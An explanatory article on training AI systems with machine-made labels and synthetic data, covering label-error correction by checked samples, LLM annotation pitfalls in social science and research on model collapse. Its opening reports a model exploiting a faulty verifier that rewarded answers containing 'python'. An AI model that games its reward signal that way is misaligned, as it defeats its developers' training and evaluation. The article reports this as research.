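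Systematic errors can be far more harmful because the model can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that they may slow, stall or ruin training, depending on their type. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python". The model's accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

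### Students that beat their teachers

In self-distillation, a model is trained on its own output, and it can improve even when nobody checks that output. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a 30-billion-parameter model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs, then trained the model on the rest without checking whether any program worked. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models they tried also improved, by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

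Their explanation fits the argument about random error. At some points in a program only one continuation is right, but the model gives a little probability to many wrong ones. At other points several approaches would work, and keeping them all is useful. The researchers cut off the least likely continuations when they sampled the training solutions, so the student's training data contained fewer of these errors but still a variety of approaches. Adjusting the original model's sampling settings without any training never got it above 43.5%. On this account, the student became better at using what the model already contained, rather than learning new facts about programming.

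The method doesn't always work. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own raw outputs can make it worse, while training it on outputs that pass its own strict checks improves it in several fields. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports gains in code generation that build up over successive rounds, but its method keeps only programs that pass a strict execution test.

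Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This removes random errors, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, the most common answer will be wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training on majority answers did about as well as training on true answers for two sets of mathematics problems. On a third set, accuracy at first rose just as fast, but later it kept improving only with true answers. A small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. The teacher may also have to stay fixed. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), training collapsed within a few steps when the teacher changed along with the student.

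Machine-made material can be more useful than correct solutions for training a student model. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the teacher model reads supporting material before scoring the student's attempts at a problem. Students did best when that material was worked examples, which the method produces without human labels. Giving the teacher the correct solution instead lowered the students' average accuracy by 9.3 points for one model and 13.0 for another. The proposed explanation is that after reading one solution, the teacher gives higher scores to steps that follow it, although the student cannot see that solution.

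That result and a search-ranking experiment in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) both support judging labels by the models trained on them, not only by their accuracy. In the experiment, one teacher scored documents singly and another scored them in batches of 20. The first teacher was better at ranking the documents already known to be relevant, but its labels trained the worse student.

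*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence that self-training has a ceiling. It identified 22 competition mathematics problems that a model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training improved the model's success on between 0 and 2 of these problems, while training on solutions from a stronger outside model improved it on 8 to 11. One of the self-training methods kept only solutions with the correct final answer, so checking answers was not enough to match the results of training on the stronger model's solutions. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, chosen because they were borderline for the model, self-training turned about 90 to 105 from solved to unsolved. Repeated tests of an untrained model produced about 8 such changes by chance.

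### Models trained on synthetic text

Some models now learn almost entirely from text that other models wrote. Phi-1.5, a 2023 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. According to *It's All Training* (2026), Phi-1.5 relied on a single way of generating text, which limited the text's variety, and later models in the series brought back selected web pages.

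*It's All Training* describes a newer recipe called SYNTH, in which language models turned about 58,700 Wikipedia articles into nearly 80 billion tokens (pieces of words) of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with about 600 million parameters, trained only on this material, averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests and 24.3% on eight open-ended ones. It trailed Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, by 4.7 and 0.7 points respectively.

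The researchers also trained two models of the same design on human-written text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Even after extra training in answering questions, these models trailed the model trained on synthetic text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. This is the best evidence here that machine-written text can be better training material than human-written text, at least for small models.

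SYNTH still depends on human work, because every answer about a fact starts from a Wikipedia passage that people wrote and edited. When the 600-million-parameter model described subjects from those articles, 79.3% of its checkable claims were correct, against 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B. Another language model graded the claims against the Wikipedia articles. A larger SYNTH model was right on 82% of such claims for subjects in its source articles but only 62% for other subjects, and it declined to describe about two thirds of the other subjects. A model trained on web text that needs similar compute to run was right on 81% of its claims about those same other subjects.

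Large developers tend to mix synthetic and natural text. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models were trained on synthetic data for code, scientific reasoning, search and software tool use, among other skills. It also cites large-scale experiments in which machine-rephrased web text reduced the training needed to reach a given level of performance, but only when mixed with natural text.

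### What the case depends on

Machine labels are good enough to train on if their errors are mostly random, as they seem to be in Zhang and colleagues' self-distillation. They are also good enough if something outside the labels, such as Wikipedia passages, tests that run the code or small sets of known answers, corrects the errors that aren't random. The wrong enzyme names in the protein databases met neither condition, because similar proteins had the same wrong name and few people checked them.

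The labels alone do not show whether the first condition holds. If 90% of scarred scans in a file have a positive label, scars may really go with the disease, or the labeller may be mistaking scars for it. Both explanations produce the same file, and a million more labels from the same source would fit both equally well. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves more generally that, without some clean examples or strong assumptions about the errors, no method can remove the damage, and the unavoidable error grows in proportion to the average noise rate. In the scan example, biopsies from a few dozen of the patients with scars would settle the question.

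## The case for checking a sample and correcting for the rest

Statisticians have turned the idea of a few dozen biopsies into a general method. They argue that people need only check a random sample of the machine labels, measure the labeller's errors there and adjust the overall result, provided that the file still shows which labels people checked. The idea is older than machine learning. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) traces it to survey statistics, where the simplest version is called the difference estimator.

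A high accuracy score is no substitute for this check, because systematic errors can create a false difference between groups. Suppose two clinics each have 10,000 scans and a true disease rate of 10%. A labeller makes no mistakes on the first clinic's scans but wrongly flags 1,000 healthy patients at the second, which has an older scanner. The labeller is right on 95% of all scans, yet the disease looks twice as common at the second clinic. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the general point that a labeller with 95% accuracy can bias a result by any amount if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying.

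### How often machine labels mislead researchers

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models relabelled the texts using several prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels. They counted a machine-based conclusion as wrong if it did not match the human-based one on whether there was a significant difference or on the direction of that difference.

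About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models and about 50% with the smallest, barely better than the 53% with labels assigned at random. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, the best model overall, produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where they did show one, it missed the difference 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

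Good labelling scores gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement among human annotators didn't predict more reliable conclusions either. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference, so researchers who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it. "LLM hacking" is the study's term for wrong conclusions that arise from such choices, whether deliberate or accidental.

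The error rates are probably lower with today's models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o. Some of the errors come from the sharp cutoff for significance, since a few changed labels can move a borderline result across it. False positives approached 70% near the cutoff, but errors remained common well away from it.

Baumann and colleagues then tested small samples of human labels. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels produced about 10% false positives, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected machine labels. They also tested two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Confidence-driven inference reduced false positives to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, which seems to conflict with their claim that 100 human labels alone control false positives better than the corrections do. However, the corrections missed real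 differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and machine labels did. With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the machine labels gave the best results on average, with about 20% of conclusions wrong.

That last result is a problem for the statisticians' position, because if a researcher has to check a sample anyway, the machine labels may add nothing. Whether they add anything depends on how the correction works.

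### Measuring the error and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that makes no assumptions about how good the labeller is. For an average or a percentage it has three steps:

1. Calculate the figure from the machine labels on all the cases.
2. On a random sample that people have checked, calculate how far the machine labels are off on average.
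3. Subtract that average error from the first figure.

The labeller from the opening example finds 90% of diseased scans and clears 95% of healthy ones. Given 100,000 scans, of which 10% truly show the disease, it marks 13.5% as positive. Radiologists then check 1,000 of these scans, chosen at random. A typical sample looks like the opening table, with 135 positive labels but only 100 diseased patients. The labels therefore overstate the disease rate in the sample by 3.5 percentage points, and subtracting that from the 13.5% for all the scans gives a corrected figure of 10.0%.

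Another sample would give a slightly different excess, so the result needs a margin of error. With n checked cases and N machine-labelled ones, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the machine labels / N).

An error here is the machine label minus the true label, so it is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 otherwise. With 4.5% false alarms and 1% missed cases, the variance of the errors is about 0.054. The variance of the machine labels is 0.135 × 0.865, or about 0.117. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.054/1,000 + 0.117/100,000), or about 1.5 points.

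The 1,000 checked scans alone would also give an estimate of 10.0%, but with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Using the machine labels narrows that margin because the radiologists then have to estimate only the labeller's errors, which vary less from scan to scan than the disease does. Without machine labels, the radiologists would have to check about 1,640 scans to get the same precision.

Using the machine labels without correction would give 13.5% with a margin of only 0.2 points. The true figure is well outside that range, even though the margin is far smaller than with either alternative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns of the same false precision in study planning, where researchers who count predictions as gold labels overestimate their chance of detecting an effect and collect too little data.

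Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data with known answers. The uncorrected machine labels gave a range that missed the true value every time. One test used protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold to ask whether cells chemically modify proteins more often in regions without a fixed structure. The researchers needed 316 checked labels to detect the association, compared with 799 without the predictions. The reduction was much smaller in a study of health insurance, from 6,653 checked labels to 5,569.

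A related approach uses the labeller's two error rates instead of its average error. If the labeller flags 90% of diseased scans, 5% of healthy ones and 13.5% of all scans, the true rate of disease must be (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%. This approach also works at a hospital where the disease is rarer or more common, as long as the two error rates are the same there. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the scoring of language models by LLM judges, and reports that most existing systems either treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or adjust them by rules of thumb.

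### When machine labels make the estimate worse

The correction can also widen the margin of error. Suppose only 1% of the 100,000 scans show the disease. The labeller still wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, so its errors vary much more from scan to scan than the disease does. The correction would then give a margin of 1.4 points, compared with about 0.6 from the checked sample alone.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the machine labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the margin as small as possible. In the 1% example, the best weight is about 0.15, and the margin is slightly narrower than with the checked sample alone. At the original 10%, a weight of about 0.65 narrows the margin from 1.5 points to 1.2.

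The weighted version is guaranteed to be at least as good as the checked sample alone only when samples are large, although *PPI++* presents this as always true. For small samples of data that follow a bell curve, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that machine labels help only if their correlation with the gold labels is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. With 102 checked cases the correlation has to exceed 0.1, which most useful labellers manage easily, but with only 11 it has to exceed a third.

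The number of unchecked items also matters, which may partly explain why human labels alone did so well in Baumann and colleagues' study. None of their datasets had more than 10,000 texts, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of the data and sometimes more than half. If the hospital had only 1,000 unchecked scans instead of 100,000, the unweighted correction would give a margin of 2.6 points, worse than the 1.9 from the checked scans alone. The method is most useful when there are few checked labels and many machine labels, as is usually the case in companies' training datasets.

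### What the correction requires

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but does not change the individual labels. The hospital then knows that about 10% of its patients have the disease, but 4,500 healthy patients are still marked positive and 1,000 diseased ones negative. This matters for AI training because a model learns from individual labels. The method can also be used to fit some statistical models, since fitting usually means minimising an average error, which the checked sample can correct. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their guarantees for convex problems, where the error has a single valley, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

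An overall correction can also be wrong for a subgroup. If all the false alarms come from patients with scars, subtracting 3.5 points gives the right overall rate but the wrong rate for those patients and for everyone else. The hospital would need enough checked scans from each group to correct their rates separately.

The sample has to be random. If the radiologists check only easy-to-read scans, and the labeller makes half as many errors of each kind on those, they will measure an excess of 1.75 points and arrive at an estimate of 11.75%. Song and colleagues point out that the data cannot reliably reveal this problem, so researchers have to prevent it when they design the study. The hospital can still check doubtful scans more often, as long as every scan has some chance of selection and the hospital records that chance and adjusts for it.

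The labeller must not have learned from the checked cases, or it will look more accurate there than elsewhere. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their test on house prices it made the margins of error too narrow. Researchers who train their own labeller can avoid it by splitting the checked cases into parts and labelling each part with a model trained on the others. That doesn't help with a commercial language model whose developer hasn't disclosed the training data, especially if the checked labels have been online for years.

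The method also requires a record of where each label came from. Suppose the hospital replaces 1,000 of the machine's labels with the radiologists' and doesn't record which ones. The file is now 13.47% positive instead of 13.5%, and nobody can calculate the correction. Marking the 1,000 labels as "checked" would not be enough, because the correction compares the two labels for the same scan. The hospital also has to keep the machine's original labels, or be able to run exactly the same labeller again.

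Finally, the checked labels have to be gold labels, and often they are not. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, in 50 tasks. For eight tasks, researchers reported no validation. For 16 others, they compared the model's labels with those of another program, and sometimes with human labels too. Eight of these 16 relied on an off-the-shelf tool, and in six the researchers had not checked whether the tool worked for their purpose. Desai and colleagues warn that relying only on comparisons with earlier measurements risks "laundering past poor conceptualizations and measurement choices into future systems".

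The samples could also be tiny, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. A sample of 50 would put the hospital labeller's excess at 3.5 points with a margin of error of 6.4 points, too wide to show that there was any excess. Human labels are not always independent of the machine's either, since reviewers who see the machine's answer first may simply accept it.

### Validation without human labels

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, proposes doing without the checked sample. Hansen argues that human labels are expensive and inconsistent, and cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models to do such tasks. The proposed test checks whether a model can use its own label to write something close to the original text. For example, if a model labels a news report "negative", it then writes many new reports on the same topic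 that are meant to be negative. Another program scores how similar they are in meaning to the original. The label fails if about 95% of reports written for that label would resemble the new reports more closely than the original does.

Two preliminary tests are meant to keep the procedure from being circular. When the model labels the reports it has written, it must give them the intended label at least 90% of the time. Reports written for different labels must also differ enough in meaning.

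These tests do find labels that a model can't use consistently. On a five-point scale, Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled two of five sample passages "mostly negative". When it wrote new passages to fit that label, it gave them the same label only 5% to 7% of the time. The main test also rejected a wrong answer about whether a bank's annual filing discussed investments.

Hansen acknowledges that one kind of error could pass all the tests: a model might swap positive and negative both when it labels texts and when it writes them. Hansen considers this highly unlikely because the errors would have to cancel out exactly. But a single mistaken assumption, applied in both tasks, could have the same effect. Suppose a model treats any company expansion as good news. It will label a report of a ruinous expansion "positive", and when asked for positive reports on the same topic, it may well write about expansions.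 The texts will match and the wrong label will pass. Hansen defends the procedure on the grounds that a language model labels and writes with the same network, but using the same network makes a shared mistake more likely.

Language models bring their own assumptions to labelling. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine models on five collections of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful speech. The models did better when their own explanation of the concept was close to the official definition. Improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of their initial mistakes. When given a definition that was wrong for the task, the models changed their answers, but their confidence did not fall.

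Hansen's own results suggest that passing the test is weak evidence that a label is right. The paper applies the test to sentences from financial news that people had labelled by their likely effect on a company's share price. For 84 sentences, the annotators had agreed unanimously and the preliminary tests succeeded. The model matched the annotators on 77 of these, and 64 of those 77 labels passed. It disagreed with them on the other seven, and five of those labels passed too. If the annotators were right, 83% of correct labels passed and so did 71% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplies the odds that a label is right by only about 1.2, though seven disagreements are too few for a precise figure. The test did slightly better on sentences that had divided the annotators, passing 40 of 53 labels that matched the majority and 16 of 29 that didn't.

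The annotators may have been wrong, and Hansen argues that the model sometimes detected what they missed. All of them labelled a sentence about restructuring costs of roughly €30 million as neutral, while the model labelled it negative, which is at least as plausible. The test can't show which label is right, because a model that consistently applied a mistaken definition of bad news would also pass. Since the labels are about share prices, price movements after each report would be better evidence than the model's consistency or the annotators' vote.

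## Whether models degrade when trained on generated data

Checking a sample can correct an estimate made from one dataset, but it doesn't address what happens when people publish a model's output, a crawler collects it and a developer trains the next model on it. The feared result is model collapse, in which models get worse from one generation to the next because they learn from earlier models' output. Some researchers call collapse inevitable and others say it is easy to avoid, mostly because they make different assumptions about whether developers keep the original data and whether the generator's errors are random or systematic. They also define "collapse" differently.

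Nearly all of this research measures how far a model has moved from its original data, not whether its statements are true. A model that preserved an error in that data would therefore not count as degraded.

### The simplest case

Suppose the model is just a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance. Someone measures the heights of n people, fits a curve to them, draws n simulated heights from that curve, fits a second curve to those, and repeats the process.

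The fitted mean is the sample's average, x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. A sample always lies a little closer to its own average than to the true mean μ, and expanding the squares shows by how much:

average of (x − x̄)² = average of (x − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

If the true variance is σ², the first term on the right is σ² on average. The second is σ²/n on average, because that is the variance of an average of n independent values. The expected fitted variance is therefore

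σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ².

The next round starts from this smaller variance and loses the same fraction, so after t rounds the expected share left is (1 − 1/n)^t. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually avoid this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. An individual run still tends to lose variance, because each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100, a typical run loses almost two thirds of its variance in 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at σ². Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the variance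 in this version goes to zero with probability 1. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since training a large model many times and averaging the results is too expensive.

The variance shrinks much more slowly when n is larger. With a million heights instead of a hundred, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99.99% of the original. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) strengthened earlier results for bell curves and linear regression, and concluded that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data is kept.

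### Why rare cases go first

The model mainly loses the extremes. At the start, about 1 height in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about 1 in 1.4 million lies that far out, even if the mean hasn't moved. The share within one original standard deviation rises from 68% to 90%, so most of the model's output looks ordinary.

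Facts in a text collection can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a fact appears three times, and a model generates a new collection of the same size, mentioning each fact with a probability proportional to its old frequency. Such facts will still appear three times on average, but about 5% of them will not appear at all, and a model trained only on the new collection cannot recover them. After ten rounds, about 60% of the facts that began with three mentions are gone. Practically all of those that began with 100 survive.

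Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, use a model of this kind to argue that collapse is not a present threat. In the model, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome is left is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. Given around a quadrillion tokens of public text in the world, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. But this estimate is based on the time until only one outcome is left, and rare facts can disappear before then. A fact with three mentions is just as likely to drop out of a quadrillion tokens as out of a million. Real language models do more than count mentions, though, so they may do better or worse on rare facts than this arithmetic suggests.

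### A language model fed its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They ran the experiment five times, and their published examples go up to generation 9.

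They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. It was 115 before any training on the articles and averaged 34 after training on the real ones. For the runs that kept no original data for later generations, the researchers describe the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of between 20 and 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues read the curves in an earlier version of the paper as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model, which better fits a rise from 20 to 28.

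In a second setting, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for all of the difference.

The samples show the damage more vividly than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of revival architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models wrote more text that the first model would have found very likely, as the theory predicts. They also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced, which the researchers attribute to accumulated errors. Discouraging repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

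The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation instead of drawing one at random, and this probably made the degradation worse. Beam search leaves out unusual wording even when the model has learned it perfectly, so the experiment mixed the effect of repeated training with the effect of beam search. On the other hand, every generation's prompts came from the real articles, which a fully closed loop would not have.

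### Keeping the original data

Developers do not normally delete the old web when they collect the new one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two possibilities directly. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. In one version the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they joined them. A fresh model then trained on the result. The published losses convert to these perplexities:

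| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, stories replaced | Round 4, stories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 7.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 6.7 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 5.5 | 9.3 | 4.9 |

Replacement had raised the GPT-2 model's perplexity to about 18 by round 10. When the researchers lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes a model favour its likeliest words, perplexity reached about 19,000. The low temperature had done no visible harm by round 4 when the original stories were kept. This supports the suspicion about beam search and suggests that favouring likely words does far more harm when the original stories are not kept.

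Models in the last column trained on larger datasets for more steps, so their improvement does not prove that generated stories are useful. To separate the effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also replaced the old stories with a generated set as large as the accumulated one. The GPT-2 model's perplexity still rose to 8.8 by round 4, so keeping the originals helped beyond making the dataset larger. This fixed starting set protected the models even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written it.

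Linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to noisy data, shows why the two versions differ. Noise in the first batch makes the first fitted rule slightly wrong. The next batch gets its labels from that rule plus fresh noise, and so on. Under replacement, every round adds as much squared error as the first one did, so the error at round n is n times the original. Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data at round i. Its noise moves the rule 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total at round n is

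1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error, and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Round | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger generated sets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

In the middle case, degradation grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a large enough supply of generated data slows the decline without stopping it.

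In this theory, accumulation keeps the error from exceeding 1.64 times its first-round value, but the generated data does no good. Someone who stopped after the first round would have had a smaller error than someone who went on to train on the generated data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found a case in which accumulation only slowed the decline. When they trained image models on photographs of faces, the error kept rising gradually even though they kept the real photographs in the training data. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses and other accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it had nearly stopped generating them otherwise. If the next model learns from that output, the effect is as bad as if the first model had lost the ability to draw glasses.

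### When a small share still matters

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the above. It concludes that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing in real data does not generally prevent it. The paper studies a single round of training on a mixture in which the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones.

A regression trained on unlimited data, a share p of it synthetic, fits both kinds of data together. It therefore learns a weighted average of the two underlying rules, a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the synthetic one. Its squared error is p² times that of a model trained on synthetic data alone. More data from the same mixture cannot reduce this error, because it does not change the average.

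At a share of 1%, this floor is one ten-thousandth of the synthetic-only error. At 10% it is one hundredth, and at 50% a quarter. Suppose the synthetic-only error is 1 and the error from having only n examples is 100/n. With 1% synthetic data, the floor equals the error from limited examples at n = 1,000,000, and more data brings little benefit after that. With 10%, this happens at only 10,000. Dohmatob and colleagues call this "strong" collapse because more data stops helping, but the model still works and may be very good by the time it stops improving.

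The two theories also assume different kinds of error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, the generator's errors come only from noise in a finite sample, so larger batches reduce them. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch that stays the same however much data there is. This is the earlier distinction between random and systematic label errors. Both results can be right, because noise from successive generations stays bounded if the original data remains in the mixture, while a bias shared by all the generated text leaves a permanent error.

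Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can suffer more from a given mismatch, although past a certain size the effect may reverse. Their experiments with small GPT-2 models on short stories agree with the theory. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) looked for the same effect in large-scale training. One round of training on rephrased web text mixed with natural text did not degrade performance. Synthetic text in the style of textbooks often did, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and the harm was most noticeable when there was little data overall. A plausible reason is that a rephrased page takes its content from a page that somebody wrote, which limits its mismatch with natural text.

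*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical paper, starts from the same error floor but finds that synthetic data can also help learning by reducing bias.

### Eight meanings of one word

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Papers often left their definition unstated, and some used several. Three of the definitions concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or growth without limit. Under the other five, a model collapses if the variety of its output shrinks towards zero, if extra data helps less than it used to, if whole groups of cases vanish or blur together, if rare cases disappear, or if it begins to produce things with no basis in the original data.

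Whether a model is judged to have collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator over several rounds, adding its output to the real images. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that accumulating data this way had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

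The results for Shumailov and colleagues' language models are similarly mixed. Their perplexity levelled off instead of growing without limit, so they did not collapse in that sense, but they did produce text that the first model would never have produced. Even in the bell-curve theorem, two different things go wrong. The variance shrinks to zero, and the average distance from the original curve grows without limit because the mean wanders. In almost every run the mean eventually settles as the variance shrinks, so a few unusual runs drive the growth in average distance.

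Confusing these definitions makes the danger sound worse than any one study found. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, that even a small proportion of such data can induce it, and that it is generally considered irreversible. Each claim has a source, and the result about small proportions concerned a model that stops improving. Reading the three claims together, however, suggests that a little synthetic data does lasting, severe damage.

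Schaeffer and colleagues predict that average error will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit, because real data stays in the collection and both its quantity and quality are increasing. They expect models to lose some rare cases but do not know how many or how fast. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the forecast is not a fully independent assessment of it, though the concession about rare cases goes against their general argument.

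### Several models at once

Many models on the web learn from one another, so a closed loop with one model represents the web poorly. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such a system as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Sources that never change, such as natural data or a frozen model, count as stable. Each round of training uses only newly generated batches, so this is a form of replacement. They define collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

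Whether a model collapses depends on where its data ultimately comes from. In one example, a model learns from two stable sources and a second model learns only from the first. Neither collapses, although the second never sees stable data directly. Another model trains only on its own output and collapses. A model that learns partly from this one and partly from a stable source collapses too. Some stable data is therefore not enough if another of the model's sources has no connection to a stable source, and a developer who buys generated data would need to know what the supplier's model trained on.

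Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Learning from Synthetic Data* how much of the degradation comes from the learning method. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach, picks the model that best fits all the training data, weighting every example equally. In their simplest problem, a learner estimates an average from batches that arrive in rounds. Each new batch mixes natural examples with examples drawn from a distribution centred on the learner's previous estimate, and the learner can't tell them apart.

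If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, as it would with clean data, though from a higher level. Above half, it falls more slowly. With 90% synthetic data, it falls in proportion to t^−0.2, so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many. With 100% synthetic data, the error never falls, and the factor of π²/6 appears again.

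When contamination is heavy, another method reduces the error by giving more weight to the first, clean batch. It requires knowing only which round each example came from. In classification problems where only the labels are generated, the standard approach can stop improving once more than half the labels are synthetic. Amin and colleagues constructed algorithms that keep improving at any level of contamination, given unlimited computation. Their proof shows that a solution exists, but it does not yet provide a usable training method for a language model.

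*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes a simple type of neural network in which successive generations, each trained on generated data, converge on a structured dataset instead of degrading. The paper notes that this may not carry over to more realistic, nonlinear networks.

Counting the generated images in each category can also miss losses within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained image generators on small sets that mixed fresh pictures of clothing and bags with the previous model's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added random disturbances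 to some of the generated images. These kept the bag count up by pushing ordinary clothing just over the classifier's boundary into "bag", but they also pushed typical bags away from the centre of their category.

The training sets were tiny and the disturbances were deliberate, so the 57% figure is not evidence about commercial models. But the experiment shows that counting machine labels can be a bad way to check whether a rare category has survived.

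### How much generated text is on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, provides the best recent estimate. The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web that the archive Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page with a detection model, Open Pangram. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

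In the first half of 2026, the rate was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org, and about 1% for .edu and .gov. The .com rate had been 3.8% two years earlier.

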